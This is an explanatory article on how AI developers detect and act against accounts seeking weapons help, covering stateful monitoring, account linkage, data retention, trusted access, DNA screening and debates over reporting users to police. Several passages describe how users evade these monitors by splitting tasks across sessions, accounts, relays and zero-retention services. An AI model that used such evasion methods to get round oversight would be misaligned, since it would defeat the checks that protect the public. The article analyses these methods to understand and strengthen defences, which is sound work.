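# Account-level detection and enforcement against people seeking weapons help from AI

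## What account-level enforcement is and how it works

Companies that run AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, forbid their users to seek help with weapons. These weapons range from biological and chemical agents to explosives and conventional arms such as guided rockets and armed drones. The familiar way to apply the rule is to train the model to refuse. With account-level enforcement, the company also looks for signs of misuse in what a user does over days or months, and acts against the account instead of only refusing a request. It may warn the user, suspend or ban the account, share its findings with other AI companies, or tell the police.

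A hypothetical case shows why a developer would want account-level enforcement. A man plans to build a device to hurt people at a public event. In the first week, he asks a chatbot to explain a principle from a school textbook. Days later, he asks for help reading a supplier's price list. He then asks why something he tested in a shed behaved differently from one day to the next, what rules a courier applies to heavy parcels, and when a certain square is busiest. A student, a shopkeeper or a tourist might send any one of these messages, and a chatbot that refused them would be of little use. Someone who read all five in order and knew they came from one person would want to investigate.

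Researchers use the term "decomposition" for splitting a hazardous task into requests that each look harmless, then combining the answers. The splitting isn't always an attempt to evade detection, since people bring any long project to a chatbot in pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company had shut down, describes a similar real case. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy goods that were probably for Russian government and defence customers, and each quote request, tender document and supplier search looked ordinary on its own.

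### Request, conversation, account, cluster

How much a developer notices depends on the unit it examines. A request is one message to the model. A monitor that checks only the current request is stateless, and none of the five requests in the example gives good reason to object. A conversation is the series of messages in one chat. The man opened a new chat for each question, so checking whole conversations would reveal nothing more in his case, although it would catch someone who stayed in one chat and gradually revealed his purpose.

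An account contains everything a user has sent under one login, including all five questions here. A stateful monitor, which judges a request together with earlier requests, can therefore consider them together. If the man had sent two of the questions under another name, or asked a friend to send them, the developer would have to look at a cluster of accounts. Identifying a cluster requires linkage, which is evidence that several requests or accounts belong to the same person or group. Even with all the questions together, the developer may still not recognise the project, which is a separate research problem.

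One account can also carry messages from many people. Many businesses reach a model through an API, a connection that lets them build it into their own products, and thousands of people may use the model through a single business's account. Reseller relays, which are unauthorised services that pass many customers' requests to a model through accounts they control, make this mixing worse. One relay that Anthropic found served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anyone looking for a pattern in such an account is therefore reading a mix of messages from unrelated people.

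Honest businesses have a partial remedy. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for API customers, asks them to attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code that stands for one end user without revealing the user's name. OpenAI can then block that user without blocking the rest of the business. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* describes a similar scheme of scrambled user IDs. Both schemes are voluntary, and OpenAI reminds its customers that a block achieves little if the blocked person can open a new account with the same business.

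### Its place beside refusals and filters

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sorts the available defences against biological misuse by function. These include removing dangerous knowledge from the model, training it to refuse, checking requests and answers with automated filters (classifiers), and controlling who may use the model. The taxonomy lists monitoring of users' behaviour over time alongside the filters, explaining that a filter may miss a malicious request that someone has broken into innocent-looking steps or spread over several accounts. All the Forum's members name filters in their published safety frameworks, but only some name monitoring over time. The taxonomy's entry on this monitoring names no company, so it shows that the industry recognises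 the practice as a safeguard, but not how a particular company, such as Google, handles a suspicious account.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a new model, OpenAI writes that it worries less about a single answer slipping past one defence because it supposes that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with things that go wrong. Refusals, blocks and bans would then together slow that person down. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis. It is most plausible for a beginner, who has to keep coming back and so gives the developer time to notice, and less reassuring for an expert who lacks one piece of information.

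Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reaches the same conclusion because of the filters' weakness. It gives the example of research into a disease that requires scientists to produce the compounds that cause it. This is dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and the text of a request often doesn't show which the user intends. Anthropic therefore says that safeguards for such material need information about the account and the institution behind it. It also wants trusted access, under which a developer gives restricted capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

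A user's history can also affect what the model will answer. OpenAI can switch GPT-6 Astra to a more cautious setting for accounts it considers higher risk, and the model then refuses a wider range of requests.

Much of account-level enforcement predates chatbots. Social networks, marketplaces and email providers have long had "trust and safety" departments that remove spam, fraud and images of child abuse, and AI developers adopted their tools and practices. One tool, hash matching, compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation. Hash matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic filed with the American clearing house for child-abuse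 material in the first half of 2026.

AI companies also inherited the practice of targeting networks instead of single posts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025. Its examples are scams, cyberattacks and government-linked influence campaigns, in which OpenAI said it concentrated on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". These inherited methods only partly suit weapons cases. An illegal image has a fixed fingerprint, and a fraud ring tends to repeat itself across hundreds of accounts. A person planning a weapon may leave neither a fingerprint nor a repeated pattern, so somebody has to interpret what he wrote.

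### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, sets out most of the enforcement sequence in one place. It deals with violence in general and lists weapons development among the forbidden uses. OpenAI notes that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more worrying.

Software does the initial screening. OpenAI runs classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists over what users write and how they behave. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that when the company's filters block a biology answer, they also start an automated review, and people join in where needed. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method for assessing an account as a whole, in which a model summarises individual interactions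 and then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that breaks the rules only in aggregate. The company gave computer use and cyberattacks as the applications, so the method's value against weapons work remains to be shown.

Trained staff then read the flagged material in context. At OpenAI, they look at the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, working in secure systems with limited access to personal information. They may find a breach of the rules or a sign that the user could carry out violence, pass the case on for closer review, or dismiss it. OpenAI says it uses people because software can detect signs of concern but can't fully determine intent.

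When a case looks serious, reviewers look beyond the request to who the user is and what else they control. In a May 2026 case, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape the immune system. Although the block had worked, reviewers noticed that a military institute was to do the research and opened an investigation. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, which blocking the request would not have revealed on its own.

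The developer's next step depends on how clear the case is. For a plain breach involving violence, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. For ambiguous scientific work, the GPT-6 Astra document lists extra monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for trusted access, loss of the most advanced biology or cyber functions, and finally suspension or a ban. OpenAI may move to stricter steps even over dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. It calls account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" in such fields. It does not give the thresholds, but says they vary between products and will change.

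API customers get more notice. If a business repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning, and it withdraws the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. This grace period makes sense for a firm that has one bad customer among thousands, though it would not for a suspected bomb-maker. For an individual end user, OpenAI blocks the identifier after a high-confidence violation and says it cannot currently undo such a block. Anthropic takes similar measures, which range from steering the model's answers and issuing warnings to suspending or terminating accounts. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company counts violations across a customer's entire API account before it warns.

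A banned user may respond by moving to another account, model or source of help, which is called displacement. OpenAI therefore bans the same user's other accounts and tries to detect and stop new ones. Anthropic calls a weapons-development case "disrupted" only when it has banned every account it could link to the actor, and in some cases it also monitors for new registrations. These measures depend on linking accounts to the same actor, and an account's content may not reveal the link. For example, eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic connected with a Russian drone-building team had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

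Users can appeal enforcement decisions at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic offers banned users a form when they log in, and has a separate review request for cases where it has put a whole organisation on hold. Appeals are needed because some legitimate users and requests will be wrongly flagged as misuse, and enforcement affects many accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons in the first half of 2026.

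Enforcement can also involve sharing information outside the company. Anthropic tells other developers when it finds that an actor has also used their models, a practice that OpenAI's April statement does not mention. Both companies may also make a referral, which means telling the police or another authority about a user on their own initiative. OpenAI does so when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, after a closer investigation that it reserves for a small subset of cases. The rules are stricter for banks, which must by law file a suspicious activity report with a government unit when they suspect a customer of crime.

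### What a developer can see

The most obvious evidence is the content of the messages, in which users reveal a good deal. The grant application in the virus case, for example, named the institute. Anthropic also compares an account's activity with typical use, looks for sudden spikes, and checks its own records against outside reports of malicious activity. Email addresses, payment details and network connections provide further evidence. The operator of the relay with more than a dozen customers used a randomly generated email address created shortly beforehand. The relay's logins also went through the same intermediary computers as a set of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Large networks of fake accounts often pay with stolen cards.

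Payment and network data can link accounts and show that a user is hiding, but many people hide their location only because Claude is unavailable where they live. Messages show what a user is working on, but often not why. A developer may find the payment and network data much easier to act on. When Anthropic banned scientists who had used Claude to redesign toxins under state research programmes, it invoked its rule on unsupported regions, so it did not have to establish that anyone was making a weapon.

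Most of this depends on keeping records, but some customers pay for zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their prompts and answers. AWS's *Data retention*, which covers Amazon's cloud service, defines it as writing no request or response data to durable storage and sharing none with the model's provider. Banks, hospitals and law firms have legitimate reasons to want this. A filter can still check each request as it passes, but the developer can't compare today's request with last week's, and a human reviewer loses most of the material they would read. In the invented example, the developer could not connect the five questions. Anthropic found that the operators of the virus researchers' platform used a zero-retention service to conceal activity in this way.

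Anthropic has since narrowed the gap for its most capable models. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts. Beginning with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers could still choose zero retention for a limited time in November 2026, subject to real-time filters and enforcement, while the company introduced a compromise. Under the compromise, the records can stay in storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse. Warnings go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to look at the data.

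That should work well against a stolen password or a rogue employee, since the customer wants to catch both, but less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. A thirty-day window is long enough to cover a hurried project, but if the man in the example had spread his questions over three months, no single window would have covered them all. Anthropic keeps material longer once it is under a safety investigation, but that helps only if something looked wrong early on.

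### Who asks for weapons help

OpenAI distinguishes lone wolves, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents in its planning for biological and chemical misuse. Anyone judging enforcement in practice has to add people who mean no harm or whose intentions are unknown, since they are probably the largest group. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says that hundreds of users had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025, and that OpenAI suspended the accounts. That figure doesn't show how many users planned harm, because novelists, teenagers and people testing the filter also ask these questions. An account's history is useful here mainly because it can show whether someone asked once or kept pursuing the question.

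A lone attacker plans to hurt people and works by himself, often with little training. He may need a lot of uplift, the help a model adds beyond what he could do without it, and he may be careless about concealment. Anthropic notes that openly stated malice often suggests an actor is not very sophisticated. OpenAI's April procedure suits this kind of attacker best because it deals with a single user who has an alarming history and whom police can visit.

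Organised groups divide the labour. According to Anthropic, a cell in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets gave separate copies of Claude the roles of programmer, researcher and reviewer, and split the work over many sessions so that none revealed the whole project. Enforcement against a single account is too narrow for such a group, because banning one member leaves the rest of the operation in place.

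State-supported scientists are even harder to judge. They have laboratories, expertise and ordinary professional reasons for most of their questions, and some may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases and does not assert that they intended harm. Referring a user to the police does little when the user's own government is funding the research, so information about such users is more useful to other developers and foreign governments.

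Any of these groups can include insiders. A vetted researcher with a genuine job will pass the identity checks for trusted access. This is one reason OpenAI keeps monitoring the users it has approved and still refuses them the most dangerous kinds of help.

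## Competing views of what account bans can achieve

Specialists disagree about how much account-level enforcement can do against people who want weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat it as an essential layer of defense. Anthropic has concluded, however, that developers should provide help with the most advanced biology only to users they have vetted in advance. Some biosecurity specialists would focus mainly on controlling the materials that weapons require, above all by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

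### Enforcement as a necessary layer

One argument for account-level enforcement is that a single prompt reveals little. The Moscow procurement manager's requests for quotes looked routine, but the same account contained briefings to the manager's director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic argues that even sophisticated users, who keep each exchange plausible, can leave warning signs that become clear when someone reads the exchanges together.

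Supporters also expect bans to make misuse harder. A banned user needs a new identity, a way to pay and often a new network route, and may lose whatever work was in the old account. Bans can help even if the user returns, because the user still faces refusals and filters, and every new account gives the developer another chance to detect the misuse. Repeated bans might end a beginner's project, but would probably only inconvenience an organised group with a stock of spare accounts.

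Investigations can also improve the other safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), monitoring reveals patterns of misuse, which helps the company decide when to act. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used its weapons investigations to improve its detection systems, and that it had recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the people the company investigates seldom stay on one platform, and that some use different AI models at different stages of their work. Publishing one company's findings can therefore help another recognise the same operation.

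Anthropic also claims that detecting these accounts can alert governments to weapons programmes earlier. Officials, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually learned about such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI developer may see a programme while its members are still planning, which leaves time for diplomacy or, in extreme cases, police action, whether or not the ban works.

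One objection to account bans is that they come late and don't last. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virus researchers' platform in May 2026, the operator was back within days. The Yemeni rocket builders had already made simulation tools that run without Claude. Defenders of enforcement can answer that bans may be worth having as one layer of protection even if they aren't sufficient alone, and that Anthropic learned more about the platform by watching it return. The answer is fair, but defenders who give it concede a lot, because a developer that watches an operator come back has gained information without stopping the work.

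Critics also say that AI developers rely on safeguards they have not shown to be adequate. Until 2025, developers could argue that their models could not help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have since said that their strongest models might be able to, so the argument for safety now rests on the safeguards. In 2025 these critics gave Anthropic and OpenAI some credit for publishing a plan and test results for their filters, but complained that Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed very little.

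The criticism that outsiders can't check how well safeguards work applies more to bans than to filters. Testers can attack a filter and count how often they get through. A May 2025 report by Anthropic on its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 lists offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside real-time classifiers, and its analysis of effectiveness opens with large-scale attacks by human testers on earlier versions of the classifiers. To test enforcement in the same way, people would have to pose as weapons builders for weeks, under several identities, without the reviewers knowing. A count of banned accounts can't replace such a test, because it leaves out everyone the developer missed. Anthropic writes in the report that the strength of its defences will shift as attackers adapt, and that it will keep reassessing them. Reassessment is sensible, but it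 doesn't give outsiders a figure they can check.

### Trusted access for the most dangerous capabilities

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that trusted user programmes were "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities", an argument based on what the models can now do. In trials it described in 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had Claude with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those who had only the internet. The trials tested only written plans, so they are weak evidence of who could carry one out. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else. Stronger models also leave reviewers less time. One customer of a reseller relay needed about an hour with Claude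 Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox.

The other premise is the dual-use problem. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and a poisoner could ask the same questions about that venom. Anthropic concluded that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". Its filters had let through most of the work in its two toxin cases because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

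That conclusion is about classifiers, and applying it to bans requires a further argument. A reviewer who can see an expert's history and institution may still be unable to tell a medical project from a military one, and an unjustified ban harms a scientist more than a blocked answer does. Trusted access shifts the burden from the developer, who needs grounds to exclude someone from an open service, to the applicant, who has to supply grounds for being let in.

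OpenAI has built several programmes on this principle. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations who they are and how they intend to use the company's main models before they get wider access to them. In April, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a separate model for life scientists, which has been available worldwide since September, but only to eligible organisations. OpenAI also argues, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, that advanced AI should give a meaningful advantage to the people who prevent and respond to biological threats, and that giving vetted partners access achieves this.

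Safeguards also hinder legitimate researchers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its filter diverted almost all biology requests to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, so a capable scientist at a small college, or with no institution, could have trouble getting in.

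Supporters reply that the realistic alternative is worse for scientists, since a developer that can't tell its users apart must either block them all or serve them all. The programmes have also grown. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported the first participants in a scheme, developed with the American government, to give life scientists the company's strongest class of model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply through a verification programme for advanced capabilities in the latest of these models.

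A harder problem is that verifying someone's identity and credentials doesn't show what they will do. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and at least one worked in what the company called a credible institutional context. A virologist in a weapons programme would still have a virologist's credentials. The best reply is that checking identity makes enforcement work better. The developer knows whom it is watching and which institution to ask, and a banned user can't return the next day with a new email address. On that reasoning, trusted access supports monitoring and bans rather than replacing them.

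The approach also suits biology better than conventional weapons. Anthropic drew its conclusion about biology, where a developer can set virology or toxin design apart from other work. The software in a guided rocket or an armed drone is much harder to set apart, because many civilian engineers write similar code. For conventional weapons, developers would therefore still rely heavily on detecting misuse after it has begun.

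### Controls on materials

Account bans and trusted access both depend on the developer controlling the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where there is no account to ban and usually no record of what the user asked. Skilled users can also remove the training that makes such a model refuse. Neither measure limits access to published research. The genome sequences of many viruses are freely available online, and scientists published methods for rebuilding viruses from DNA more than two decades ago. People who focus on these limits look instead to control something that a weapon-maker still has to obtain from somebody else.

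*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes the fullest case for synthetic DNA as the place to intervene. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field, wrote the paper. With research partners, they compared more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA. An order also shows who the customer is and what they want, and a DNA sequence is much better evidence of purpose than an order for petri dishes. Gene-length DNA is hard to make at home, and only about 200 companies sell it, roughly 70% of them in China, the United States and the European Union.

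The essay ranks DNA first among the points of control but does not claim that controls on models are useless. Its evidence on AI assistance suggests why controlling DNA might matter more, at least for now. Sentinel Bio helped fund a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, although the people who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. IFP expects later models to do better, and treats DNA screening as a way to gain time while vaccines and other defences improve.

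Screening can work even if some sellers don't take part, according to a model from IFP. In the model, a buyer may give up before ordering, find a company that doesn't screen (by searching or by chance), get past one that does, or try again after a failure. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% changes almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly once the share passes 50 to 60%. IFP sets a target of 80%.

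In a simplified version, the buyer's chance of success depends heavily on persistence. Suppose that 80% of companies screen orders, that screening catches 90% of dangerous ones, and that the buyer picks companies at random. Each order then has a 72% chance, *s*, of being stopped. If *g* is the chance that a stopped buyer gives up or is arrested, the buyer eventually succeeds with probability (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*(1 − *g*)). A buyer who always quits after one failure succeeds 28% of the time. If half of failures end the attempt, the figure is about 44%, and a buyer who never quits and is never arrested eventually succeeds. If half of failures end the attempt but only 20% of companies screen, the buyer would succeed about 90% of the time.

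The random choice also matters because a buyer who knows which companies don't screen can go straight to them. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of companies that screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison fits account bans less well because LoJack led police to the thief, while most banned users lose only an account.

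Anthropic's 2025 essay makes the main argument against relying on controls over materials, which is that cheaper DNA, standard laboratory kits and easily available equipment have made materials less of a bottleneck. IFP starts from the same trend. The DNA for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today. But IFP argues that a cheap product can still be a good checkpoint if buyers have to get it from a few companies. I think the two views are compatible, because DNA can become cheaper while a few companies still control its sale.

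The checkpoint is still weak. In June 2026 most of the screening was voluntary, and the IFP essay gives a first-hand account of receiving a short fragment of the Ebola genome at a shared office, with no questions asked. Benchtop machines that print DNA could let people bypass the sellers. A buyer can also order short pieces from several companies and join them later. This is the physical equivalent of decomposition, because each company sees only a harmless fragment. Work on a shared clearing house to catch such orders has only begun.

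AI may also make screening harder. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* calls it an open question whether screening can keep up with design tools that disguise what a sequence does. IFP replies that companies have already patched their software against design tools from about 2023, and that in experiments on a few harmless proteins, the disguised versions didn't reliably keep their function. It accepts that this margin of safety could shrink quickly, and supports new screening methods that use AI to predict what a sequence does.

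DNA screening also does not cover explosives, most chemical weapons or conventional arms. Governments can restrict the chemicals used to make explosives, but the Yemeni cell's rocket used a flight computer of the kind found in phones. When the parts are that ordinary, an AI company that helps with the software may see more of the project than any hardware seller does.

### Where the views are compatible

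Few of these people think one kind of control is enough. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces an open letter whose signatories include the heads of major AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI. The signatories ask the US Congress to require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders and customers and keep records, so that investigators can trace a threat even when no single sequence would have raised concern. AI developers give much the same reason for keeping account histories.

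Christine Wormuth, head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, signed the letter and called screening critical. But she wrote that it should not be the only guardrail, and named managed access to technology as another. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise treats safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical points of control.

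IFP suggests that DNA companies and AI platforms join their systems through a credential that a researcher earns once and uses with both. This would spare scientists repeated checks and could expose suspicious behaviour that no single company would notice. It would also place a lot of trust in one credential, which a dishonest insider could hold as easily as anyone else.

In practice, these views disagree about what a developer may release when relying on bans to deal with misuse. Someone who considers enforcement strong enough might offer advanced biology help to the public and ban those who abuse it. Anthropic's position rules that out. A supporter of material controls would expect some users to get the knowledge anyway and would put any additional money into screening.

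### The factual questions that divide them

What account bans can achieve depends largely on whether a monitor can detect a hazardous task after a user has split it up. If it can, bans will reach careful users as well as those who announce their plans. Otherwise, enforcement will mostly catch careless users, and the case for checking users in advance becomes stronger.

The ability to recognize a weapons project is of little use when the requests that make it up are spread across separate accounts, so it also matters whether developers can link accounts that belong to one actor. Trusted access makes this easier by tying each account to a verified person or institution, but it can't connect that person's requests with what they do on an open-weight model they run themselves.

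The number of legitimate users banned by mistake affects how early a developer can act. If mistakes are rare, the developer could ban accounts on fairly weak evidence and interrupt a project sooner; otherwise it would have to wait for stronger evidence or use trusted access, which requires users to show they are legitimate first. A fair comparison of bans and trusted access would count both the scientists wrongly banned and those denied trusted access.

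The effect of a ban also depends on whether the banned person gives up. As with DNA orders, even a high chance of detection achieves little against someone who can keep opening accounts at no risk. A ban can still do some good if the person's next source of help is worse. In one of Anthropic's cases, filters confined a researcher working on bird flu to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mostly clerical help.

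## Competing views of when to report users to the authorities

A developer can ban a user who wanted a weapon without telling anyone outside the company, and people disagree about whether it should also report that user to the authorities. Much of this debate has taken place in Canada since February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. Some Canadian politicians and lawyers concluded that the law should require such reports. OpenAI instead loosened its own criteria for reporting users, and civil-liberties specialists worry about people being reported by mistake.

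### A legal duty to report

The argument for a duty to report begins with the ban's limits. The ban may not have ended the attacker's access to ChatGPT, and it alerted nobody who could have visited the home or checked for guns. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged in a letter to the Canadian government that the attacker had a second account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public. According to Digital Journal, the family of a girl gravely injured in the shooting is suing OpenAI for failing to notify the police.

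Supporters also argue that no single organisation may know enough to recognise a dangerous person. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and had once seized guns from the household, while OpenAI had seen only the conversations. Diab, a Canadian law professor who specialises in civil liberties, uses these facts to argue against a duty to report in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*. He says that companies have only "fragments of language" and can't interpret them without knowing about the person's life. But the same facts can support a duty, because the police could have combined the conversations with what they already knew. In a weapons case, the missing information might be a chemical purchase or a DNA order, which a developer can't look up.

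David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants the federal government to set a "clear and transparent threshold" for reports. He told paNOW, a Canadian news site, that this would protect the public and also shield companies from privacy complaints. In February, the federal justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to change the rules if OpenAI did not act quickly (Carrier Management, 2026). But the online safety bill the government introduced in June contained no duty to report. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained about the omission (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

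CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, compares AI developers with banks and health professionals, who must report certain dangers. It argues that when public safety is at risk, "no institution should be trusted to set its ...". Diab replies that a developer's task is harder than a bank's because the developer has to interpret what people write and predict what they will do.

American prosecutors have also asked for more reports. In December 2026, 21 of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, saying that many platforms fail to "alert law enforcement to significant risks". According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they want the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or to mental-health crisis teams. A developer could agree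 to all of these requests without any new law.

Any law would have to settle whether companies must report only what they find or must also search for it. OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor accounts, so a duty to report their findings would require little extra surveillance. But it could give a less careful company a reason to stop looking, since it would then have nothing to report. A duty to search would remove that incentive, but it troubles civil-liberties lawyers most. One of them, Jenin Younes, says in Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026) that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is probably "a bridge too far". Younes also accepts that AI might help people commit mass-casualty attacks, and that this concern is hard to dismiss.

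### Company discretion

Under OpenAI's procedure, the company decides whether to report a user to the authorities. Its reviewers banned the Tumbler Ridge account but did not find what O'Leary called "credible and imminent planning". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, reports that OpenAI also feared "over-enforcement", which could harm young people if, for example, police arrived unannounced at their door.

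The best reason to let companies decide when to report users is that assessing a threat takes judgment. Diab notes that clinicians consider a patient's intent, capability and inclination, along with psychiatric history and access to weapons, and still find the task difficult. A company that faced penalties for missing a case would probably report ambiguous ones to protect itself. Diab would prefer that governments negotiate voluntary standards with each large developer, with help from police and mental-health specialists.

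Discretion also allows a company to correct itself quickly. By the end of February, OpenAI had brought in behavioural experts for difficult cases and made its criteria more flexible. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the account it had banned but not reported in June 2025. But the reversal weakens the case for discretion, because the same evidence fell below the company's threshold one year and above it the next, and outsiders heard about the change after a massacre. Geist (2026) observes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Canada's AI minister had to meet OpenAI's executives to learn how their policy worked.

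### Restraint

People who favour restraint point out that asking a question is seldom a crime. Users ask chatbots for help with crime novels and violent games, or vent their anger. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera (reprinted in the Dominican Republic Post) that current models can't "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. The outcome of a referral may not show who was right. When Anthropic reported a man over apparent threats to its chief executive, he said he had been joking, and the police did not charge him. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another referral that led to a felony charge against a woman in Florida, but the charge doesn't prove that she would have attacked anyone.

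A mistaken report can do serious harm. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns that low reporting standards could expose users to "police investigations or worse". *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a reporting law but concedes that a police visit can startle people and escalate. It proposes that experts screen reports first, though it accepts that screening can't remove the risk entirely.

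Diab also expects some private conversations to change or stop if users believe that anything they type could reach the police. A chemistry student might avoid a legitimate question about a toxic compound. Someone with violent thoughts might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have suggested help, and the developer would then not see the warning signs either.

Geist argues that the principle would be hard to confine to chatbots, since emails and stored documents also pass through technology companies. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says that people would be reluctant to have Google "actively monitor emails" and report on them. But an AI developer has more reason to monitor conversations than an email provider, which only carries messages, because a chatbot may supply the instructions that a weapon-maker lacks.

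The law can push companies towards reporting users even without explicitly requiring it. In an *Epoch Times* article, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, fears that the Canadian bill's unclear obligations, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, will lead companies to monitor more and disclose more to the police.

Geist favors restraint in reporting, but he accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better than only banning it. He wants companies to publish their reporting standards and the number of disclosures they make each year. If those standards prove too strict, he wants the government to develop uniform ones. His position is closer to Eby's than it appears in the public debate, since both want the threshold for reporting published in advance.

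### The imminence problem

An imminence test works well when a user says he will shoot a colleague on Friday. The police can warn the colleague, prepare for that day and check whether the user owns a gun. Users planning ordinary violence often reveal less. O'Leary said that OpenAI had loosened its criteria because a user may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. The company still looks for a risk of imminent violence, so the change mainly affects how much a user has to reveal.

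Weapons research can continue for months without meeting that test. In the invented case of the man planning to attack a public event, only his last question, about when a square is busiest, hints at a target, and by then he has already built something to test. If he looked up the square on a map instead, the developer would never see a target. A group such as the Yemeni rocket builders may work on a weapon before anyone has chosen a target, and whoever chooses it may never use the chatbot.

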